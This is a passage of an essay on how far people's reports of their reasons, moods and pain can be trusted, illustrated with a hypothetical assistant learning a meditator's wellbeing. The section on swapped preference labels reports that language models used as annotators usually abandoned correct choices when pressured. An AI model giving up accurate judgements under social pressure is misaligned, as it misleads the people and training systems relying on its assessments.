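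A listener therefore can't rely on fluency or confidence to tell which explanations are true. False explanations can sound like true ones even when most explanations are true, so the similarity doesn't establish the more radical possibility, raised by Johansson and colleagues, that explanations of real choices are mostly confabulated too. The experiment also measured what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious, and the researchers have no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them.

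### Swapped labels

Annotators who compare replies to train reward models make much the same kind of choice, between two things they have only just seen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the swap experiment on this task with 50 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person picked the better of two AI replies 20 times. After four of those choices, the next page showed the rejected reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification.

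People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unchallenged. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Wu sorted the justifications by which reply they drew on.

| Response to the swap | Number of trials | What the person wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | An objection that this was not the chosen reply |
| Accepted | 42 (21%) | Reasons that fit only the substituted reply |
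| Recall | 69 (34.5%) | Reasons that fit only the reply originally chosen |
| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Vague praise that could fit either |

One participant had preferred a reply that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The substituted reply wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Full confabulation like this was the least common of the three kinds of response to an undetected swap. More people gave reasons that matched their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something of why they had chosen it even though they missed the swap. Participants missed 91% of the swaps but clearly invented reasons much less often. Language models did most of the sorting, with manual checks, so the exact share of each kind is less certain than the count of 18 detected swaps.

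Wu's experiment shows that annotators are poor at catching wrong labels, not that 91% of training labels are wrong. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the replies, and the system records the choice the annotator made. To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu took about 160,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, reversed a random share of them, and trained two reward models on the result, one based on DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma, which has 2 billion.

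Wu measured how reversing some of the labels affected two quantities on fresh comparisons. The reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for the DeBERTa model and 32.6% for the Gemma model. Pairwise accuracy, which is how often the preferred reply gets the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed and by 4.5 points at 30%.

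The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two can come apart. Suppose again that 73 annotators in 100 prefer reply A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1. If 30% of their labels are reversed at random, the number who appear to prefer A is

0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2

and the estimated gap falls to the natural logarithm of 59.2/40.8, or about 0.37. Reply A is still ahead, so a test that only asks which reply scored higher records a success. The system has nevertheless lost most of its information about how strongly people prefer A. An assistant needs that information as soon as it has to trade one good against another, such as Ruth's wish for an undisturbed evening against her need for sleep.

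Random errors also do less damage than errors concentrated in close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. Wu expects choice blindness to be worst for close comparisons. The evidence comes from a further experiment on fifteen language models, which developers might use in place of human annotators. The models were more likely to accept a false statement about which reply they had preferred when their preference was weak. Most usually corrected such a statement if it came without pressure. But when someone described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the thirteen models that Wu tested cleanly abandoned it in a median of 91.4% of trials.

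Wu asked participants to judge short texts unrelated to their own lives and did not ask them how anything felt. Someone who can't tell which of two paragraphs she preferred a moment ago may still know that her knees hurt.

### One hundred homes

The strongest evidence that people can know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three, people made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine features. Two studies used homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they chose. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to report on it.

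To find out what had driven the choices, Morris and colleagues fitted a weight w between −1 and 1 to each feature. In the fullest version of their model, the value of an option is the weighted sum of its features x:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Morris and colleagues multiply the difference in value between two options by a number, β, that represents how consistently the person follows the values. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the result into the chance that the person picks each option.

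Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. Home A scores 1.0 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so it is worth 0.79. Home B scores 0.4 and 0.9, so it is worth 0.48. With β at 4, this person picks A about 78% of the time. The fitting works backward from the 100 choices to the weights that best account for them.

Many people choose more simply than this. They may go by a single feature, treat all features as equally important, or note which option is better on each feature without considering by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted six models to cover the possible combinations of these strategies, and found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, which probably made people look more ignorant of their own choices than they were. In simulations with known weights, the fitting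 procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly.

Afterwards, participants rated how much each feature had mattered to them. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding everyone who did so, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate in describing their overall method. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

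The other two studies used the kind of test Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each of 421 observers watched all the choices of one earlier participant, and earned more money the more accurately they described how that person had chosen. The choosers got no such bonus, but their average correlation was still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers who were demographically similar to the chooser were no more accurate, which counts against the idea that the choosers were merely applying theories common among people like themselves.

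By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, then, people have some private knowledge of why they choose as they do. They might get it by observing the process directly or by remembering what they had been attending to, which Nisbett and Wilson would count as knowledge of contents. Morris and colleagues favour introspection but accept that their data can't exclude other explanations. Whichever explanation is right, asking people for their reasons gives a learning system information that even a careful, well-paid observer of the same choices would miss.

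Specialists underestimated how well people would do. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean forecast was 0.44, and the highest, given by three of them, was 0.80.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. Some of that spread is noise, since each person's score rests on only nine features. The researchers also gave participants questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, an attention test and a reasoning test, among other measures, but none predicted accuracy once they corrected for the number of comparisons. So Ruth's assistant couldn't find out how well she knows her reasons by asking whether she considers herself self-aware, even if decades of meditation have made her confident in her answer.

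The design also does not test whether people's choices make them happier, which matters for welfare. Morris and colleagues check reports against choices, so a high correlation means only that people know what drives those choices.

### Stated weights as predictions

Few learning systems will have 100 controlled choices from one person, so it helps to know how informative a person's own account is when there are fewer. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, had 239 people make 14 choices, each among three homes with six features. The participants then divided 100 percentage points among the features to show how much each had influenced their choices. They repeated both tasks with new homes a day or two later.

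The weights that people stated in the first session predicted 81.5% of their choices in the second. The weights that the researchers fitted to their first-session choices predicted 83.6%, and guessing would get a third right. Both sets of predictions also used the choices to establish which version of each feature a person liked, such as a short commute or a large garden. The stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 in one session and 0.53 in the other. Those correlations compare people with one another on each feature, so they aren't directly comparable to the 0.80 for homes. But for predicting the next choice, asking people how much each feature mattered worked almost as well as inferring it from their choices.

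### Reasons people would like to have

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* examined a more sensitive subject than how people weigh a kitchen against a commute. In five experiments with 2,191 participants, researchers compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Some outcomes concerned only the participants themselves, while others concerned benefits to other people, where it is flattering to have generous motives.

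The reports generally tracked people's choices closely and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers experimentally shifted people's preferences, the reports shifted too, so people weren't just repeating a fixed self-image. But people tended to misstate how much they cared about others when their motives departed from their own standards, which made the honest answer unwelcome.

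Unlike a remark about her commute, Ruth's explanation for eating less is open to this bias. She has worked towards freedom from craving for decades, so she has a reason to prefer that explanation to "I felt sick" or "I forgot". She may still be right, but the high accuracy people achieved with homes is a poor guide to how accurate she is likely to be here.

### Why people pass one test and fail another

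The experiments are compatible if people can know some causes of their choices but not others. The people who explained their choices well had mostly been attending to the cause they were later asked to report. They saw the homes' features in a table, and the instructions had told them to watch how they chose. The shoppers were attending to the stockings and had no reason to notice which side of the display they favoured.

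The home studies also could not have detected the kind of error found in the stockings study. Their models had no weight for whether an option appeared on the left or the right, and Morris and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the same side on more than 80% of trials, which was a sensible way to remove people who were clicking without reading. The results therefore concern how well people know the influence of features they were considering, and provide little evidence about influences that nobody would think of as a reason.

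Attention can also be improved after the fact. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the swapped-face experiment, but had an expert interviewer guide participants in describing how they had made some of their choices. With that help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with at most 26% for Johansson's participants. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. The result is limited evidence for that conclusion, because people can notice a swap by remembering which face they chose, without knowing what made it attractive. A long interview may also make them examine the card more closely. Still, Johansson's participants evidently missed many of the swaps because they hadn't paid enough attention, which is easier to fix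 than an inability to notice them.

The studies also differed in how soon participants were asked for their reasons, but delay can't explain why people choosing homes reported their reasons more accurately than people choosing stockings. Nisbett and Wilson generally asked their questions within seconds or minutes. Participants in the home studies had to wait at least seven seconds before each of their 100 choices, so more than eleven minutes had passed before anyone asked them anything. Repetition probably helped them, since it is easier to describe a rule one has applied a hundred times than whatever influenced a single decision. Delay should still make reports less accurate in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to forget the real influences over time and fill the gap with more stereotyped explanations, and Ruth is explaining a change that took place over six weeks.

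The form of the question also matters. Someone asked "Why did you choose her?" can easily invent a reason from the face on the card. Rating nine listed features leaves less room for invention. A list can help people recall causes, but it can also leave out the real cause or suggest a false one. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet when the experimenter asked whether it had influenced them, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Similarly, if an assistant asks Ruth "Is it because you're stressed?", she may say yes because the question suggested it.

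Nisbett and Wilson give an example close to Ruth's case. People with insomnia tended to blame the stress of their lives, or even chronic anxiety, and to overlook overheated rooms, irregular hours and smoking just before bed. Stress seems a more fitting cause because the effect is large. Such explanations are also hard to dislodge. An insomniac who sleeps well during a dreadful week can decide that the stress must have exhausted him. Ruth could similarly explain a sudden large dinner as a brief return of old habits.

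The assistant has dated records of her meals and sleep, so it is well placed to check for mundane causes that people miss. It could see whether she skips lunch mainly on days when she meditates at noon, and whether she started missing meals before or after she says the cravings stopped. If she started two weeks earlier, the loss of craving can't be the whole explanation. The assistant could also ask about a particular meal on the day she misses it, starting with what she was doing at the time and whether she felt hungry. Those questions are about contents, so she can answer them without a theory of why she eats.

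## Reports of feelings, present and remembered

Asking Ruth whether she is hungry as she skips a meal avoids the question of causes, but it assumes that she can tell. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their current feelings well, even if they explain them badly. Some philosophers doubt even that, and their doubts matter more for a lingering mood than for a sharp pain.

### Mistakes about the present moment

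Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that most people are poor judges of their own ongoing experience, even when they are calm, attentive and in no hurry. For example, most people he asks say they see a wide area of their desk, perhaps a square foot, in sharp detail at any one moment. He checks this with a test borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a person takes a playing card from a deck without looking at it, stares straight ahead, and slowly brings the card in from the side at arm's length. The card has to come almost to the centre before the person can tell a jack from a queen, because the eye picks up fine detail only within a degree or two of where it points. Schwitzgebel suspects that whenever people wonder whether some part of a scene is clear, they look straight at it, which makes it clear.

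The card only tests what people can see, and their experience might be richer than that. But most of those who practise attending to the edges of their vision tell Schwitzgebel that their first answer was wrong. If the first answer was right, they are wrong now, so they have made a large mistake either way.

Schwitzgebel finds the same problem with reports about thinking. At a seminar in 2002, professional philosophers spent a week discussing whether thought has a feel of its own, beyond the images, inner speech and emotions that accompany it. At the end, 17 said that it does and 8 disagreed, though all of them had plenty of experience of thinking to draw on. Schwitzgebel doubts that their minds differed as much as their answers did, since people's bodies and behaviour vary only within limits.

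In his example from emotional life, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He considers this sincerely, finds no anger and says so. He writes that he is wrong, as he usually is on these occasions, because she can tell more about his feelings from his face than he can by introspection.

None of this is a controlled experiment, and the story about the dishes assumes that his wife is right. Bayne suggests in *Introspective Insecurity* that the two sides in the seminar vote may have disagreed about words, because they meant different things by a thought's having a feel. Most of Schwitzgebel's questions also concern fine details of experience that Ruth's assistant rarely needs to know, such as how wide the clear region is or whether joy is located in the chest.

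In *Introspection and Expression*, a 2007 blog post, Schwitzgebel himself accepts that people are fairly good judges of what they think and how they feel. He argues that when someone yelps "that hurts!", the pain produces the words much as it produces a grimace, without her inspecting her mind. If a doctor then asks what the pain is like and she answers "a dull throbbing in the middle of the knuckle", she is introspecting, and he expects more errors in that kind of report. So an assistant that presses Ruth for ever finer descriptions of her peace may get more detailed but less accurate answers.

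### Moods that people stop noticing

The philosopher Daniel Haybron worries that people may not know how happy they are. Bramble (2019), in *Unknown pleasures*, quotes his example of a refrigerator that whines because of a bad bearing. After a while you no longer hear it. When the compressor stops, you discover that you have a headache and that the noise had been spoiling your day. Haybron adds that anxious or stressed people may learn of their state only from its physical symptoms.

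People notice a refrigerator's hum when it stops because of the contrast. A mood that builds up over weeks has no such moment. If Ruth has been slightly more tired each day for six weeks, she may have nothing recent to compare tonight with, and she could sincerely describe herself as "at peace" while having forgotten what being rested is like. She might learn more from one long night's sleep than from another hour of introspection.

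Philosophers disagree about what the person experienced before the whine stopped. Fred Feldman denies that there was any unpleasant experience. He holds that the whine set off vibrations in the ear but was not part of what the person felt, and he argues that nobody could notice the end of something they were entirely unaware of. Chris Heathwood replies that the person must have been dimly aware of the whine, but would not have reported it if asked. Bramble rejects both answers. He points out that you can walk into a café and notice a favourite song only as it fades out, so the first thing you notice about a sensation may be its ending.

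If Feldman is right, Ruth has no felt strain to count because she notices none, though the lost sleep may still damage her health. On the other views, an honest "I feel fine" can leave out something that is making her days worse.

Reports of happiness are harder to make. In guest posts on Schwitzgebel's blog, Haybron argues that if happiness is a matter of how people feel, then someone who says she is happy has to add up many feelings over a long period and decide what balance counts as happy. Researchers have often set the threshold at a bare majority of positive feeling. By that standard, a person who cries herself to sleep every night could be happy if the rest of her day goes well enough. Asking people whether they are happy is also a loaded question, since admitting to unhappiness can feel like admitting failure. Haybron recommends asking about something more specific.

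Even more specific questions may miss part of how a person feels. Haybron (2007), in *Feeling bias in the measurement of happiness*, asks how researchers should change or supplement measures such as the episode-by-episode diary that Krueger and Schkade used. He doubts that a sum of passing feelings captures a person's deeper emotional condition. He notes elsewhere that people sometimes laugh more than they cry after a death in the family, and that how easily they cry may reveal more about their condition than how often.

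### Intense pain and diffuse mood

Schwitzgebel concedes that it is difficult to be badly wrong about a vivid pain, but says that basing a general view of introspection on such cases "rigs the game". Bayne answers that basing one on the hard cases rigs it too. He and Maja Spener had argued in 2010 that introspection is secure in some domains and insecure in others, so a failure in one gives little reason to distrust it everywhere, and the useful task is to find out what makes the hard cases hard.

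Bayne's tentative explanation is that judgements about the world support some judgements about experience. Someone looking at a red tomato is ready to judge both that she is having an experience of a red tomato and that a red tomato is in front of her. Bayne calls her judgement about the experience "scaffolded", because she can use one judgement to calibrate the other. Someone who only imagines a tomato has no such support.

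On this account, people should be good at reporting strong pain. When Ruth's knee hurts, she is usually also ready to judge that something is wrong with the knee. She can press it, shift her weight and feel the pain change. A general flatness has no location to press, may have no clear beginning, and need not make anything in the room look different. Bayne also suggests that emotions such as boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another more than the words imply. If peace and numbness blend in the same way, Ruth may be unable to say which she feels because neither word fits.

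Pain isn't always clear either. Schwitzgebel mentions mild pains that people confuse with itches, and a footballer who sincerely denies that he is hurt. But these are mostly mild pains or pains felt in the excitement of a game, so pain is still generally clearer than mood.

Everyday skills offer another reason to trust some reports. Schwitzgebel (2013) discusses Spener's argument that certain abilities work only if people know their own experience fairly well. Bayne gives Spener's examples of adjusting binoculars and ordering food in a restaurant. Someone who couldn't tell a blurred view from a sharp one would never get the binoculars right. How many abilities depend on introspection in this way remains an open question. Still, the idea fits Schwitzgebel's own explanation that people are overconfident about their experience because "no one ever scolds us" for getting it wrong. If Ruth misjudges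 where her knees hurt, she gets some correction because moving the cushion won't help, but nothing comparable corrects her when she misjudges her mood.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, thinks philosophers and psychologists overrate introspection, but that rejecting it entirely is not credible. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, calls himself a "despairing and conflicted friend" of introspection and says its real foes are people who think they have a far better method. Ruth's assistant can sensibly give "my knee is killing me" a good deal of trust, and "I've been calm lately" rather less.

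### Catching single moments

"I've been calm lately" is also a generalisation, and people may be worse at generalising about their experience than at describing a single moment. Since the 1970s the psychologist Russell Hurlburt has developed descriptive experience sampling, a method for collecting descriptions of single moments.

The participant goes about an ordinary day wearing a beeper with an earphone. It sounds at random, perhaps every half hour on average, so she can't prepare for it. At each beep she immediately notes down whatever was in her experience in the last instant before the sound. After about six beeps she stops for the day. Within 24 hours an interviewer goes through the notes with her, usually for about an hour. If she wrote "thinking about dinner", the interviewer asks whether the thought was in words, a picture or some other form, and tries not to favour any answer. They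 repeat this over several days. Hurlburt treats the first day largely as practice, because people tend to begin by explaining what they are generally like.

Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used the method with 30 students. Inner speech and feelings each appeared in 26% of the sampled moments, with some overlap, and the students differed greatly. Hurlburt has found that people's general claims about themselves often don't match their sampled experiences. Some participants who are certain they think in words find few or no words in their own notes.

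Schwitzgebel, a critic of the method, debates one young woman's samples with Hurlburt in their book *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). The notes are brief and the interview may come many hours later, so she may fill in details that were never there. A participant may also describe each moment in line with her own theory of her mind, and an interviewer who keeps asking about words and pictures can teach her to find them. Hurlburt answers that careful questioning and practice reduce these errors, but there is no independent record of the moment to check either view against.

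Even so, when a person's general claim about their experience conflicts with a set of samples, the samples have an advantage, because describing one moment is much easier than generalizing about many. Samples are least reliable for mood. If people report a feeling in only a quarter of samples, they may feel no emotion the rest of the time, or they may be reporting what stands out at the beep and missing background feelings.

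Ruth's watch could do a crude version of this by buzzing at random times and asking one short question. If she said she was at ease 18 times out of 20, that would be better evidence of how she felt than her remark in the evening. Her answers would not show that she uses the word "peace" as other people do.

### What people remember of pain

*What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes a textbook in which the psychologist Michael Argyle writes that people who say they are happy are happy. It notes that Kahneman disagrees only because people can misremember how they felt from moment to moment, so remembered utility can differ from total utility.

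The best-known evidence comes from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), in which participants went through two unpleasant trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, they held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which still hurt, but distinctly less for most people. When participants later chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

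The design is clever because the long trial contains the whole of the short one and then adds more pain. This makes it worse while it lasts, however one weighs mild pain against severe pain. *Combining Experiences Over Time* observes that much of psychology assumes, at least implicitly, that people's view of a whole experience rises and falls with their view of its parts. In this experiment, people judged the long trial more favorably even though it contained more pain in total.

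Kahneman and his collaborators explain this with duration neglect and the peak-end rule. Duration neglect means that the length of an episode has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. Under the peak-end rule, their judgement roughly follows an average of the worst moment and the last one.

Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination with a flexible camera. They randomly assigned patients to the usual procedure or to one with a short interval added at the end, during which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum. This was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. On a ten-point scale, patients with the longer procedure rated the final moments at 1.7, against 2.5 for the others. They also rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9. In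 the following years, 43% of all patients had another colonoscopy. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of returning were about 1.4 times as high in the group with the longer procedure.

Half a point is a modest effect, and the peak-end rule isn't the only formula that fits people's memories. A meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found that the average of the peak and the end strongly predicted overall verdicts, but that a plain average of all the moments did about as well. Duration had almost no effect, which is awkward for a learning system because a plain average ignores duration too. An hour of mild pain has the same average as a minute of it.

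Suppose that on Monday Ruth's knees ache for the last twenty minutes of her sitting, and the ache gets steadily worse until the bell. On Tuesday the same thing happens, but she then sits for ten more minutes in an easier position, and the ache fades. The table gives her rating out of ten for each five-minute block.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each five minutes | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 5, 2 |
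| Sum of rating × minutes | 100 | 135 |
| Average of worst and last | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 |

Adding up the moments makes Tuesday worse by 35 points. If Ruth's memory follows the peak-end rule, she will say on Wednesday that Monday was much worse. An assistant that learned only from her remembered ratings could recommend longer sittings with more pain in them, as long as they ended gently, and her later ratings would seem to confirm that the advice had worked.

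Whether that would be a mistake depends on what pain is bad for. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if doing so softens the memory of it. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma. In the colonoscopy trial, the milder memory may also have helped patients, because doctors can catch cancer early in those who return for examinations. Ruth gains no similar benefit from misremembering how much her knees hurt. The assistant can keep both records, using her reports during the sitting to estimate how it felt and her later memory to predict whether she will want to do it again.

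### What a seven means

Whether Ruth reports a feeling in the moment or from memory, she has to turn it into a number, and her seven may not mean the same as her neighbour's. In a guest post, Haybron imagines Tiny Timsylvania, where everyone is mildly depressed but likes to count their blessings, and Archie Bunkerton, where people complain however well things are going. A survey of life satisfaction would rank the two places as much by these habits as by how well people's lives are going.

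The entry on happiness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains when errors in self-reports distort comparisons between groups. Cheap thermometers that are all inaccurate can still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. In the same way, self-reports might correctly show that unemployed people are less happy than people with jobs, even if every individual rating is too high. The comparison becomes unreliable when the groups misreport in different ways. The French might score below Americans because they describe similar lives less cheerfully.

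In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise a problem with happiness surveys that would remain even if everyone meant the same thing by each answer. Surveys often offer three answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". We know the order of these answers but not how far apart they are. Suppose ten gardeners all answer "pretty happy", while among ten meditators three answer "not too happy", three "pretty happy" and four "very happy". Scoring the answers 1, 2 and 3 gives the gardeners a mean of 2.0 and the meditators 2.1. But if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is twice the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", "not too happy" should score 0, and the meditators' mean falls to 1.8, below the gardeners'.

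If no meditator had chosen the lowest answer, the meditators could not have fallen behind, however the three scores were spaced. But people who give the same answer are not all equally happy. The gardeners might all be close to "very happy", while the meditators who answered "pretty happy" might only just have reached that level. Bond and Lang show that the conditions for a secure ranking of means are so strict that real surveys are unlikely ever to meet them. Economists usually rank groups anyway by assuming that the underlying feelings follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in each of nine prominent areas of happiness research by assuming a skewed distribution that they considered plausible.

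One response is to compare medians. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues point out that the person in the middle of a group stays in the middle however one stretches the scale, so respacing it doesn't change a ranking by medians. But a median doesn't show how miserable the unhappiest people are, which is often what one most wants to know. In the invented example, both medians fall within "pretty happy", so we learn very little from comparing them.

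Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reply that many reversals require people to use the scale in strange ways, with enormous gaps between some neighbouring answers and tiny ones between others. The nearly linear relationships that Kaiser and Oswald found between ratings and later actions fit this reply but don't prove it, since a curve in how people use the scale could cancel a curve in how feelings lead to action.

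Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) supplemented the ratings with data on how long people take to answer. Someone far above the line between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should choose faster than someone close to it, so response times carry information about differences within a category. Their online survey confirmed that pattern. The results contradicted the usual assumptions about the hidden distribution in some cases but broadly supported the conclusions that researchers draw from them. Bond and Lang's proof still holds, but it concerns what ratings can establish on their own, and a chat assistant could easily supplement Ruth's ratings by recording how long she takes to reply.

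### Correcting for how people use a scale

Response times don't show whether Ruth simply scores generously, so researchers also use vignette studies, in which everyone rates the same invented person. This might be Maria, who sleeps well and sees her friends every week but worries about money. If Ruth gives Maria an 8 and her neighbour gives Maria a 6, Ruth's scale seems to run two points higher, so her own 9 corresponds to about a 7 from the neighbour.

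Gary King and colleagues (2004) used vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in government. Chinese respondents initially reported having more say, but Mexican respondents came out ahead once the answers were corrected for how each person rated the people in the vignettes. The method assumes that everyone understands Maria's situation in the same way and judges her by the standard they apply to themselves. Both assumptions might fail for Ruth. She may consider money worries more serious than her neighbour does, or judge herself more harshly than she judges a stranger.

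Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, developed a broader set of calibration questions, designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. They include vignettes and simple visual judgements, which leave less to interpret. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in scale use that were related to demographic characteristics, so the differences would not cancel out in a comparison of groups. Correcting for people's general habits changed the results in some standard applications but not in others. A visual question can show that someone favours the top of every scale, but it can't reveal a habit that applies only to feelings.

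People also change how they use a scale. If the March retreat showed Ruth a happiness she had never imagined, an evening she would once have called a nine might now be a seven, and her ratings would fall although she felt no worse. The opposite error is more dangerous here. She could keep answering nine while growing steadily more exhausted, because her standard for a good evening has fallen with her energy. Asking her to rate Maria again every few months would reveal some of this drift. So would asking her today how she felt in January and comparing her answer with what she said then, though this relies on her memory.

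A commenter on Fabian's blog about wellbeing research recommends anamnestic comparative self-assessment, a scale with personal endpoints. The person recalls the best and worst moments of her life, then places her present state between them. This helps the numbers keep the same meaning for her from month to month. But the endpoints are memories too, and a new best moment moves the top of the scale. If Ruth's best moment is now a day from the retreat, the assistant can't compare her ratings from before and after March unless it asks her to place both periods on the new scale.

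## Expectation: changed experience or changed report

Ruth's ratings can also change because of what she expects to feel. Her teacher has told her for years that the ache in her knees will fade once she stops resisting it. She used to rate it 6 out of 10 at the end of a sitting, and now she rates it 3. If expecting relief has made her knees hurt less, the 3 is accurate, and the relief adds to her welfare as much as relief from a pill would. If it has changed only what she says, she is in as much pain as before, and an assistant that relies on her rating will underestimate it.

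Or her standard for "painful" may have drifted, so that she now keeps the higher numbers for injuries.

| What the teaching changed | Pain she feels | Her rating | Does she mean it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her pain | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Only her answer | 6 | 3 | No |
| Her standard for "painful" | 6 | 3 | Yes |

A changed standard is hard to tell from real relief. Suppose Ruth calls a sensation painful whenever its strength, s, is above 5. If the teaching takes 2 points off every sensation, she will use the word only for sensations that would once have been above 7. If it leaves her sensations alone and raises her threshold from 5 to 7, she will use the word in exactly the same cases, because

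s − 2 > 5 is the same condition as s > 7

More yes-or-no answers won't help, and neither will her honesty, since she is honest either way.

### A cream called Prodicaine

Much of the evidence on expectation comes from placebo analgesia, the pain relief people get from a sham treatment. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran the largest single brain-imaging study of it, with 392 participants and preregistered analyses. They gave participants the same cream twice, described once as "Prodicaine", an effective painkiller, and once as a control cream with no effects. Participants saw pain ratings that they believed came from earlier volunteers, which were lower for Prodicaine. The researchers then secretly applied milder heat to the skin treated with Prodicaine, so participants felt less pain there.

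In the scanner, both patches of skin received the same range of heat. Participants rated their pain from 0 to 1, on a scale that put "weak" at 0.061 and "moderate" at 0.172. The average rating was 0.183 with the control cream and 0.129 with Prodicaine, about 30% lower. Average ratings of painful pressure were also lower with Prodicaine, at 0.097 compared with 0.134, although the researchers had used only heat to build participants' belief in Prodicaine.

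The NPS, the brain signature that the researchers used as a measure of nociception (the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli), did not fall with Prodicaine. The statistical evidence favoured no effect by 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. The NPS was evidently working, since it rose when the heat or pressure did. The SIIPS, a brain signature that covers influences on ratings that the NPS misses, fell with Prodicaine for both kinds of pain.

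Pain includes evaluation as well as nociception. How much an ache hurts can depend on how threatening it seems, so if a doctor tells Ruth that her knees are sound, the same signals from the joints may hurt less. Expectation could reduce pain by changing this later evaluation without changing the NPS, so the participants may have been in less pain rather than only thinking they were.

The drop in the SIIPS doesn't prove that people felt relief, either. Like any measure anchored to ratings, the SIIPS may partly reflect how people choose a number. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues leave open whether the evaluative processes it captures are trivial biases or lasting changes in how people respond to pain.

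The researchers give two reasons to doubt that participants reported relief just to please them. The first is that the relief was about as large as in earlier placebo studies, which suggests that their study put no extra pressure on participants. This is weak evidence, because participants in the earlier studies could also guess what the researchers hoped for. The second reason is better. If the drop in the SIIPS came from trying to confirm the hypothesis, one might expect a larger drop in people who expected more from Prodicaine before the scan, but they did not show one. Still, a rating of expected relief may not measure how much someone wants to please the researchers.

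Participants who reported more relief did tend to show larger drops in the NPS. Differences in skin sensitivity could produce this correlation even if the placebo didn't reduce nociception in anyone. If the skin under the Prodicaine happened to be less sensitive, a participant would report less pain there and show a weaker NPS response, whatever the cream was called.

### Being told and finding out

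Participants in the Prodicaine study both heard that the cream worked and felt it work. Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, examined how much feeling relief adds to being told to expect it. They pooled data on 409 people from 16 studies. In five studies, the researchers only told participants that a treatment would help. In the other eleven, they added conditioning, which typically means secretly weakening the painful stimulus so that people feel relief.

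Words alone reduced pain by an average of 9.2 points out of 100, and words with conditioning reduced it by 12.2. Adjusting for age, sex, pain without the placebo and differences between studies reduced the gap to 1.3 points (95% interval −0.2 to 2.9), so the extra relief from conditioning is small and uncertain. None of the studies used conditioning without words, so they can't show what it does by itself.

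The brain data suggest that the two methods may also work somewhat differently. After conditioning, participants who reported more relief tended to have lower NPS responses, with a correlation of −0.19. With words alone, the correlation was −0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance. Having experienced relief may therefore affect the processing of harmful stimuli more than only having heard about it. But both correlations are weak, and differences in skin sensitivity could have contributed to them.

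Spisak and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of perception as inference, in which the brain combines what it expects with what the senses deliver and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. In its simplest form,

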